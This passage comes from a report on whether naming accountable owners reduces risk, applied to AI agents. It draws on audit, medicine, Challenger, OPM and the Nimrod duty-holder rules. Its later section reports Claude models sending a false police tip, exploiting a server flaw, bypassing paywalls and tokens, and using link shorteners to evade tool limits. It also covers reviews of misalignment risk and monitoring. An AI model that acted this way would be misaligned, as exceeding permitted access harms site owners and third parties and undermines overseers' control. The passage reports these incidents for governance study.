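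The Department of Health told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that nine months was too short for the benefits to appear. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) then compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it. On a different scale, from 0 to 1, continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among patients over 75 and from 0.422 to 0.397 among younger ones. The difference between the two declines was not significant.

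The share of patients over 75 with an emergency hospital admission rose from 19.9% to 26.2%, a larger relative rise than among younger patients. This doesn't show that having a named doctor caused more admissions, because everyone in the study was two years older in the second period, and health may decline faster at 80 than at 70. Younger patients also gained a right to a named GP in April 2015, halfway through the second period, which could have hidden some of the rule's benefit. Still, even with the extra time, the study found no sign of the improvement the department expected.

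The most plausible reason for the failure is that the rule changed what practices recorded but not how patients got appointments. Practices had to tell patients their doctor's name and enter a code in each patient's record so that NHS managers could check compliance. The policy did not change booking systems, and the standard letter told patients they didn't need to do anything, so receptionists could go on offering whichever doctor was free.

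The named doctor therefore had the responsibility but lacked one of the conditions for real ownership, the power to carry it out. The retailer could repeat this mistake by reporting to its board that 80% of its agents have named owners without checking whether those owners can stop the agents.

### Executives who certify accounts or answer for a department

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each company listed in the US to personally certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison. The PCAOB cited these certifications in 2009 when it argued that signing would make auditors feel more accountable.

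The effect of the signature is hard to isolate because the same law also created the PCAOB and required companies to assess their internal controls. If accounts became more reliable after 2002, any of these changes could be the cause, as could the Enron and WorldCom scandals that led to the law. Executives may also have become more careful because of the threat of prison, which a retailer can't attach to an acceptance record.

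The UK's Senior Managers Regime is closer to risk ownership. Since March 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime later expanded to insurers and then to most other financial firms.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, published an evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2020 that drew heavily on surveys and interviews. Most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is useful evidence that managers noticed the regime and took it seriously, but firms have a reason to give their regulator a positive answer. Their opinions also can't show whether banks mistreated fewer customers.

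To find that out, researchers would need to compare conduct, such as upheld complaints, at firms that joined the regime at different times. Even that would be difficult, because most smaller financial firms joined in December 2019, a few months before the pandemic disrupted nearly everything such a study might measure.

In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed making the regime less burdensome. A lighter regime could provide another comparison if regulators measure conduct before and after the changes, as well as asking managers what they think.

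### Software with a main author

Software researchers have studied whether code has fewer defects when it has a clear owner. In the best-known study, done at Microsoft in 2011, Bird and colleagues treated a component as having a strong owner if one developer had made most of its changes, whether or not that developer was officially in charge of it.

Components with stronger ownership had fewer defects. One explanation is that when many people each change a little, they are more likely to misunderstand one another or build parts that don't fit together. A later study of Office, Windows, Exchange and Office 365, also at Microsoft, again found that stronger ownership was associated with higher quality.

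Results elsewhere are less consistent. Foucault and colleagues found the same relationship in seven open-source projects, but according to *Governing the Commons* (2024), ownership mattered less than the size of the code or the number of recent changes. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (Borg and colleagues, 2023) cites a replication, possibly the same one, that found no link between ownership of individual files and their defects, even after allowing for size. It also cites a study of nine open-source systems in which files were less likely to be defective if one developer owned more than 85% of the code.

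Weak ownership may correlate with defects because a component full of bugs attracts many people to fix them. A difficult component may also both need more developers and have more bugs. One test would be to give some components stronger owners and see whether their defects fall, but *Code Ownership* (2024) reports that no study had investigated whether enforcing strong ownership reduces the risk of defects.

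Some teams deliberately do the opposite and let everyone change any of the code, a practice called collective code ownership. A survey of 509 developers, which *Governing the Commons* also describes, linked this practice to better technical quality. Survey answers are weaker evidence than defect counts, but they suggest that shared responsibility can work when people know the code and follow common standards.

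Even if strong ownership does reduce defects, the reason may be that a component's main author knows it well, rather than that they are accountable for it. Borg and colleagues studied 40 company code repositories and found that developers who had contributed little to a piece of code were especially slow at resolving issues when the code was poor. If the retailer names an engineer as the owner of an agent that someone else built, it won't get the benefit of that knowledge until the engineer has learned how the agent works.

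### How closely these people resemble an agent's owner

The cases differ in how much the named person could do, what they risked and who could see their name. The last column gives the nearest role for an AI agent.

| Named person | Power to act | Sanctions | Who sees the name | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit partner | Can insist on changes or refuse to approve the accounts | Penalties and lawsuits, even before naming | Investors and the public | Accepting official |
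| Named GP | Little control over which doctor patients see | The rule set none for poor continuity | The patient and the practice | Owner in name only |
| Executive who certifies accounts | Runs the company or its finances | Fines and prison for wilfully false certificates | The public | Chief executive accepting a high risk |
| UK senior manager | Runs the area they answer for | Fines and bans | Regulators and the public | Business owner |
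| Main author of code | Can rewrite it | Mostly reputation at work | Colleagues | Technical owner who built the agent |

The audit partner resembles the accepting official because both approve work that other people did. However, the partner comes from an outside firm and follows detailed professional standards, while the retailer's operations director is an insider with no established standards for judging a refund agent.

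Audit partners also had a lot to lose before anyone published their names, so naming an owner could make a bigger difference at a company where nobody answers for an agent than it did for auditors. The named-GP study is a reason for caution, though. Very few patients just under 75 had a named doctor, so naming one had room to make a difference, but it didn't change which doctors patients saw.

An agent's owner can have more direct power than a named GP. If the head of customer service can disable the refund agent, they don't need a receptionist's cooperation. The English result is therefore a good guide to what happens when a company only fills in a register, but not to what owners with a working off switch can achieve. It also concerns continuity of care, which depends on patients' choices and doctors' rotas as well as on the named GP's efforts.

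The UK's senior managers are the closest match on paper, since each has a defined area, the authority to run it and a document describing their responsibilities. But a bank's managers answer to a regulator that doesn't profit from the bank's sales, while the refund agent's owner answers to an employer that saves money every day the agent runs.

Publishing names may add less pressure than its supporters hope. Cunningham and colleagues cite early evidence that investors didn't trade significantly more or less around the time American audit partners' names appeared. They also cite an experiment in which people were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts. Investors may therefore care about a partner's record when someone shows it to them, but not look it up themselves. Companies usually keep the names of agents' owners internal,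 and their internal audit teams could compile the same kind of record by listing each owner's past incidents.

Public naming also requires keeping the records accurate. Eight years after the American rule began, the PCAOB (2025) reported that many of the deficiencies its inspectors found involved the forms. Some of these probably concerned details other than the name, but a company without inspectors should expect its own register of owners to contain errors too.

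Stronger penalties don't necessarily produce better work either. *Three essays on institutional conditions that enable audit quality* (2024), a doctoral thesis, examines a Dutch clawback arrangement that puts audit partners' pay at risk. Partners mainly responded by reducing the risk to their pay, and there was little evidence that their audits improved. If the retailer's head of customer service lost part of their bonus after every undeserved refund, they could similarly protect it by having the agent refuse every doubtful claim.

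## Signed acceptances that came before disasters, and who was blamed

Studies of auditors and doctors measure small changes across thousands of ordinary cases. Official inquiries into disasters cover very few cases, but investigators can question the people who signed and compare what those people knew with the documents in front of them.

### The Challenger booster seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was meant to hold if the first failed.

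The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault to a 1977 test, in which the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, didn't think the problem was serious. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, called the company's view of the joint "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, but the shuttle started flying in 1981 with the same basic joint design.

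In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They moved the joint to "Criticality 1", the category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and that have no reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The people who waived the rule didn't really believe the new classification. Weeks later testified that people saw the booster as one of the "least worrisome things" in the programme. Glynn Lunney, a programme manager who was also involved in the approval, had assumed that the second ring would still work most of the time.

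From early 1984, hot gas damaged seals on most flights. In April 1985 the first sealing ring in one nozzle joint failed completely. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum engineers had calculated, and the second ring was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which is supposed to stop launches until someone solves the problem or shows that it won't recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six launches in a row, and all six shuttles came back safely.

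The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, but a different kind of joint failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the calculations were wrong for one joint, they were suspect for the other.

Senior officials received much less information than their staff had. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis warned that cold weather made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top-level review, it had been cut to a one-page chart that omitted temperature and listed the risk as acceptable, partly because there was a second ring. NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring two years earlier.

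Before Challenger's launch, staff also marked the seal problem as closed, so nobody raised it as an open constraint in the final reviews. Mulloy called the closure an error. Managers from Thiokol and Marshall signed certificates that the boosters were ready. The commission found no mention of the O-rings in the certificates or in the several inches of paper from the readiness reviews.

Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior officials responsible for the launch, didn't know about the constraint or the six waivers. They also didn't know that, the evening before, Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), or that its engineers still objected after their managers withdrew the advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that officials who knew all the facts would have launched. However, ignorance at the top is only part of the explanation, because the commission also found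 that a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 had been detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

### How accepted faults become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, concluded that there was still a safety margin and came to expect that much damage. They then judged the next flight against the new expectation. Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the rules, which made the drift so hard to see. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

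The commission's evidence supports much of this. Under NASA's procedures, every Criticality 1 part needed a waiver, so signing one was routine. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who warned most strongly about the seals, testified that some of the test results had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly" under normal conditions.

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's explanation substitutes culture for power. On this view, the engineers hadn't accepted the deviation, and managers overruled them. There is evidence for this too. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a failure could kill people, and Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, thought the company should stop shipping motors. When the commission asked whether Ebeling had said so, the answer was "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

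Vaughan's account fits the years of waivers better, and Perrow's fits the last night, when managers had a written recommendation against launching and withdrew it. The slow drift is probably the greater danger for the retailer. Suppose the history check stops 210 undeserved refunds in February, just above the limit of 200, and the operations director waives the rule that would cut the refund cap. In March it stops 240, which looks like a small rise from 210. By summer the director could be waiving the rule at 350, a figure they would have refused in December.

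Escalation of commitment makes this more likely, so the retailer could send any second waiver in a row to the chief executive. The first line could state the original limit and the number of earlier waivers.

### Expired authorisations at the US personnel office

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles personnel matters for the federal government. Each of its systems needed a current authorisation signed by an accepting official, but OPM kept systems running after the signatures expired. After a large breach, Michael Esser, who led audits for OPM's inspector general, told Congress that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation in the 2014 fiscal year had missed the deadline (Esser, 2015, *OPM*). OPM had 47 major systems in all.

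Two of the 11 hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself. Another two belonged to the office responsible for background investigations, including those for security clearances. The inspector general's own office co-owned one of the 11.

The inspector general recommended that OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting the systems down. Archuleta rejected the idea, according to The Washington Times (2015). Esser thought a main cause of the delays was that system owners faced no consequences when an authorisation lapsed.

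In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer issued a memo that extended every authorisation that had expired or would expire by September 2016, according to an audit that beSpacific quotes. OPM saw little point in renewing them individually because it was modernising its computers and would have to authorise all its systems again afterwards, Federal News Network reports. The inspector general warned of "extreme risk". By November, up to 23 major systems had no valid authorisation, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2015).

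The OPM breach exposed the personal information of 21.5 million people, according to CU Times' *OPM Struggles With Security Compliance* (2015). Archuleta resigned in July 2015, CIO Dive reported.

The lapsed authorisations were a sign of poor security, but there is no good evidence that they caused the breach, and Esser didn't say they had. Auditors later wrote that a system without an authorisation isn't necessarily insecure but has a "significantly higher risk" of unidentified weaknesses, according to GovCon Wire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017).

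Weak logins are a more direct explanation. None of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with an identity card, and a House committee's 2016 investigation found that the attackers had used a contractor's stolen credentials. According to the committee's chronology, the attackers copied the background-investigation files in July and August 2014. The inspector general's final audit report, which included the advice about shutdown, came out after that, in November.

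In 2016 OPM hurried to get missing authorisations for its systems signed, in what it called a "sprint". The new signatures meant little, because the assessors didn't have enough accurate information to make valid decisions about risk, according to auditors' findings reported by GovCon Wire.

The retailer can avoid the first of these problems by having an agent's access end automatically on the expiry date. It should also forbid renewing several agents with one memo.

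### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was that fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe.

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, and a Ministry of Defence team had written one for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

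BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives deliberately didn't tell the customer how many hazards were still open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team also signed, without reading them carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable".

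Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed. The people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality.

The organisations responsible for the Nimrod had separate roles, somewhat like the retailer's three owners, but each could assume that another had done the checking. The retailer could make that harder to assume by asking each owner, before signing, to name the worst unresolved risk in another owner's part of the record, which would be difficult without having read it.

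Haddon-Cave criticised ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the ministry's Nimrod team, two at QinetiQ and two successive heads of the ministry's logistics organisation. The two heads had overseen years of cuts and reorganisation, with a target to cut costs by 20% in five years. The blame extended well beyond those who had signed the safety case.

### Named duty holders for risk to life

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new system of "duty holders", according to a December 2009 statement by Haddon-Cave. A duty holder is a named officer who is personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft in their area. They must keep that risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

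The current rules, in the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, give duty holders unusually strong powers:

- They should stop routine flying if they can't show that the risk meets both tests.
- Those who run a fleet should have "all the levers necessary" to manage its risks.
- The ordinary chain of command may not try to influence their safety decisions.
- If a senior officer or official overrules their objection in the annual budget, that person must be named as the owner of the decision, and the duty holder still can't be obliged to accept the risk.

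The regulator must also endorse most duty holders, based on evidence of their training and experience. In an emergency, an operational commander can send aircraft beyond the duty holder's limits, but must be ready to justify the decision afterwards.

The retailer could easily copy the rule about overruling. If the head of customer service asks for a daily limit on refunds and the finance director refuses to pay for it, the finance director should sign for the extra risk.

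It is hard to tell whether duty holders have made flying safer, because the ministry introduced them along with a new regulator and a new approach to safety cases. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), which covers British defence as a whole, finds that organisations still treat governance activity and expressions of confidence as effective control of risk, and that these "do not reliably predict safe outcomes". Unclear ownership remains a recurring problem, though the clearest examples come from activities on land.

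The Ministry of Defence is changing its duty-holding arrangements, and the Defence Safety Authority warns that a poorly supported change could make serious risks harder to manage. In its September safety model, the Ministry of Defence (2026) still describes duty holding as a way to match accountability with authority and resources in high-risk activities.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

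One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, and much of the press coverage focused on them. Elish argues that automation had also given pilots less practice at flying by hand, then required them to do it when it was especially difficult.

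The clerk who approves refunds above £100 could end up in the same position. If fraudsters take £50,000 through the agent, the retailer can point out that the clerk approved every payment, even though the clerk had only a few seconds for each one and no say in how the agent worked. A manager who unknowingly inherits an agent from a colleague who has left faces the same risk.

The usual reply is that this is an argument for naming the right person. Blame isn't misplaced if the owner understands the agent and can stop it, fix it and refuse the risk. The duty-holder rules are a serious attempt to put this into practice, and they make it much harder to blame a junior officer for a senior officer's budget cut.

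This answers the fairness objection, but it doesn't show that a powerful owner will prevent the harm. Mulloy told the commission that he had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness to launch. He knew about the damaged seals and could have held up the launch, yet he kept waiving his own launch constraint. Moore had the authority to stop the Challenger launch but lacked the information he needed. An off switch can even put more misplaced blame on the owner, because everyone can say afterwards that the owner should have used it.

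### Personal liability of security chiefs

The retailer's head of security is the person most likely to worry about being blamed for a leak. Two American cases have made security chiefs nervous about signing anything. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, former security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. Hackers had copied the data of 57 million people in 2016, and Uber paid them $100,000 under an agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

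In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's updates, and the SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

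Sullivan's crime was concealment, and the SEC's claims against Brown were mainly about the company's public statements. Neither case was about someone who honestly recorded a risk and accepted it. But the SEC used internal warnings about weak security as evidence that the public statements were false, which gives security staff a reason to put less in writing. Making sure the company's public claims match its acceptance records is better protection than writing less. If the head of security estimates that a hijacking could happen once a year, the retailer's website shouldn't call the refund agent completely secure.

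Two cases aren't enough to establish how courts will treat an AI agent's owner, especially outside the United States. Brown's case also shows that someone can spend two years as a defendant without a court finding them liable.

### Acceptances that leave no inquiry

Inquiries examine signed acceptances only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a company signed 1,000 acceptances, 900 of them carelessly, and ten ended in disaster. Even if carelessness made no difference, investigators would probably find that about nine of those ten had been signed carelessly. To learn whether careful signing helps, they would also need to know how many of the other 990 were signed carefully.

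These cases all lack a comparison group. NASA waived its rules for every Criticality 1 part, and most of those parts never destroyed a shuttle. At OPM, 36 of the 47 major systems had valid authorisations, but nobody has published a comparison of how often attackers broke into systems with and without one. Other military aircraft may have had equally poor safety cases and flown safely until they retired.

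Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators knew which joint had failed, so they could pick out the memos about it from the other warnings that NASA's managers received. But the commission found one pattern that managers could have seen in time. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. The night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, so they missed the effect of cold. Learning about risk acceptance from disasters has the same weakness, because it leaves out the acceptances that no disaster followed.

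A company could examine its signed acceptances before a disaster by drawing a random sample each year, including those for agents that have caused no trouble, and asking the signers what they thought they were accepting. Asking Lunney this in 1984 would have shown that he was counting on the second ring.

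## What is known from organisations that run AI agents

Most of the evidence about who owns AI agents comes from surveys. Companies that could profit from the answers paid for many of these surveys. A seller of agent-security software, for example, gains if customers hear that most companies are unprepared. The figures may still be right, but they depend heavily on who answered and exactly what the sponsor asked.

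### How common ownership is

In a survey of 514 security chiefs, between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said that no single executive is accountable for AI governance (Hinton, 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*). IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, which recruits executives, ran the survey.

At companies with revenue below $1 billion, the accountable executive is most often the security chief (26%). At those with $1 billion to $10 billion, it is most often the chief information officer (38%). At the largest companies, a chief AI officer holds the role slightly more often than the chief information officer (22% to 18%), but only 73 people from these companies answered, so the gap is about three people.

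These answers probably overstate how common it is for individual agents to have an owner. A retailer with a chief AI officer would count as having an accountable executive even if nobody was responsible for its refund agent. IANS and Artico counted executives, and the other recent surveys counted companies or opinions, so none gives the share of agents with a named owner.

*AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 2,000 technology executives by IBM's research arm. Two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. The word "fully" makes this easy to agree with, because nobody fully controls a system that runs on a supplier's model. IBM also sells software for governing AI.

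When the communications software company 8x8 asked technology leaders whom they hold accountable for an AI agent's mistakes, 52% named the chief information officer, even when someone else controlled the agent (Kervin, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*, 2026). In a Wharton business school study described in Bramwell's *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (2026), managers found it unclear who should be responsible.

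If these answers are accurate, many companies have accountable executives who, like England's named GPs, are responsible for a result that other people largely determine.

### Tracing an action to a person

A named owner can't explain what an agent did if the logs don't show which agent did it. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 business leaders in February 2026. Only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). That figure excludes anyone less than very confident, and leaders may overestimate or underestimate their ability. They were also pessimistic in general, with 97% expecting a serious security or fraud incident involving agents within a year.

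A more widely repeated figure is that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Koch and Wellbrock cite it, and so does Stojan, but both got it from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that announced it in March 2026. The two citations therefore count as one piece of evidence. The association later included the figure in a research note that it labels as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. The note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods.

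The same note offers a plausible explanation for the 68%. It reports that 43% of organisations run agents on shared accounts and 31% let agents use a person's own identity. In the second case, the log shows the name of a person who may not have been present when the agent acted.

A company can learn more about itself from a one-day check than from these surveys. An internal auditor could pick 20 agent actions from last week's logs, ask who is accountable for the agent behind each one, and count how many they can get a name for by the end of the day.

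### Whether companies with clear owners do better

For its *State of AI trust in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored the maturity of their "responsible AI" practices on a four-level scale. Organisations with clear ownership of AI, particularly those with dedicated AI governance roles or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function.

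The score partly measures ownership itself, so the benefit may be smaller than this large difference suggests. Two of the score's five areas are governance and the governance of agents. If the overall score is a simple average, an organisation that scored two levels higher in each of those two areas and the same in the other three would come out 0.8 ahead, which is the whole difference. The real gap is probably spread more evenly, but McKinsey's averages can't show how much of it reflects anything beyond ownership itself.

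Money could also explain the gap. McKinsey found that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI had much higher scores. A company with that budget can afford both an AI governance officer and good monitoring, and the monitoring might work just as well without the officer. The causation could be reversed, if companies create such roles only after their programmes have matured. Many respondents were responsible for AI governance themselves, so they were in effect assessing their own work.

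Harm would be a better outcome to compare than maturity. About 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey, or roughly 40, reported an AI incident. If half the sample had clear risk owners, and this halved their incident rate from 8% to 4%, about 10 of them would report an incident, compared with about 20 of the others. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so a survey of this size could easily miss a benefit this large.

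Even a larger survey could mislead, because organisations can only report incidents they notice. A company whose risk owners read the logs might report more incidents than one where nobody reads them.

IBM's latest breach-cost study has a different weakness. All 602 organisations in its sample had suffered a data breach, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, so the study leaves out organisations that avoided one.

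Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 38% of companies in the 2026 study had a strict approval process for AI deployments, down from 45% a year earlier. This is the study's closest measure to signed acceptance. Only 19% reported coordination between their AI governance and security teams, which a company with separate owners would need. The study draws a different sample each year, so the fall in approvals doesn't show that any company dropped them. The study also doesn't show that approvals prevent breaches, since companies that avoided breaches might have had them just as rarely.

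The study also found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, as ASIS International notes in *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. But only 40% of all the breached organisations used access controls on AI models and data, so most of those whose breaches did not involve AI probably lacked them too. The higher rate among organisations with AI-related breaches still fits the idea that permissions matter.

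Emerging Europe also reports that identity and access management was associated with breach costs about $226,000 below the $4.99 million average. The researchers looked at each factor separately and didn't claim that it caused the difference. IBM, which paid for the research, sells identity and access products.

### What an owner would have changed

Incidents can show more clearly than surveys where a risk owner might have made a difference. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved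 murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

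An acceptance record for the task that produced the police tip would have had fields for forbidden uses and for who could be harmed. Anyone filling them in would have had to consider that a random web page might contain a form whose submissions a real person reads. Someone might then have blocked the model from submitting forms, which would have prevented the false tip. But a person could also write "none expected" in those fields, and Anthropic may already have had someone in charge of the task.

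An owner might have been more likely to shorten the delay than to prevent the tip. No one could read everything that Anthropic's models do, so the owner would have needed an automatic alert for submitted forms and a duty to respond to it. Without the alert, the owner would probably have learned about the tip no sooner than anyone else.

Ownership looks more relevant to another set of incidents, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Each side may have assumed the other had closed the connection.

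Before the tests began, a single owner of that integration could have taken a few minutes to try loading an outside web page from inside the environment. But an owner who relied on the partner's assurance would have made no difference, and a checklist item could have worked as well as a good owner.

How Anthropic found the incidents supports a different part of the practice. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says this search missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models. They then found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million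 transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

This is only one case, but preparing evidence for an outsider revealed something an internal search had missed. The retailer could copy this with little effort by having someone from another division ask for the refund agent's logs twice a year.

Amazon reportedly responded to a series of outages by requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes to its code. Each sign-off covers a single change, so the policy wouldn't show whether accepting the risk of a whole agent works. It could still show whether sign-off by senior engineers catches mistakes, if Amazon measured the results well.

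A fall in outages wouldn't be enough to show that Amazon's rule works. Companies tend to introduce such rules after an unusually bad period, and the following months would probably be better anyway. The rule could also reduce outages just by slowing engineers down so that they make fewer changes, so the right measure is outages per change. Amazon could learn much more by comparing teams that adopted the rule earlier with teams that adopted it later.

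### Outsiders test a written risk judgement

Companies rarely let outsiders examine their risk judgements and publish the result, but Anthropic has done so several times. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report divides this argument into separate claims and gives Anthropic's confidence in each. For example, Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden capabilities. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

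This is much more detailed than any acceptance record a retailer would write, but in both, the structure lets a reader accept the conclusion and still reject one of the reasons for it.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

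If a risk is rated low because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next model could raise it, whereas a limit built into a payment function would still apply after the upgrade. The retailer's record should therefore state what keeps each risk low.

A control can also fail while people still rely on it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the personal blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap it had not noticed for eleven months in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous use. Anyone who relied on those classifiers when accepting a risk during that time accepted more risk than they knew.

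The misalignment review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but reviewers may soften their wording in advance when they know a company can veto their criticism.

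Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for a November review of another section, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to trigger action before harm occurs, so disagreement about whether a model has crossed it matters even when both sides consider the risk low.

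An outside review can also change the report it examines. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report too.

These reviews are a good model for questioning a signed judgement, but they concern a developer assessing the risk of catastrophe from its own models. A business customer accepts the risk of smaller, more frequent harms and knows much less about the model than its developer does. The reviews can't show which side was right, because a few months without a catastrophe would be consistent with either a moderate or a low risk.

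### A study that could settle the question

None of these surveys or reviews measured harm before and after companies named owners for their agents. Koch and Wellbrock write that their framework, which includes named owners, still needs validation through case studies, expert interviews or similar work. Case studies would help with the details, but they couldn't separate the effect of naming owners from the effects of other changes a company makes at the same time.

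A large organisation could separate them by introducing the practice to its teams in random order. Suppose 40 teams each run an agent that makes frequent decisions. Researchers divide the teams at random into four groups of ten. Nothing changes in the first quarter. Then, one group at a time, the teams get owners with a working off switch, a budget and access to the logs. Each group also starts using signed acceptance records two quarters after it gets owners.

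| Quarter | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| 2 | Owner | No change | No change | No change |
| 3 | Owner | Owner | No change | No change |
| 4 | Owner and record | Owner | Owner | No change |
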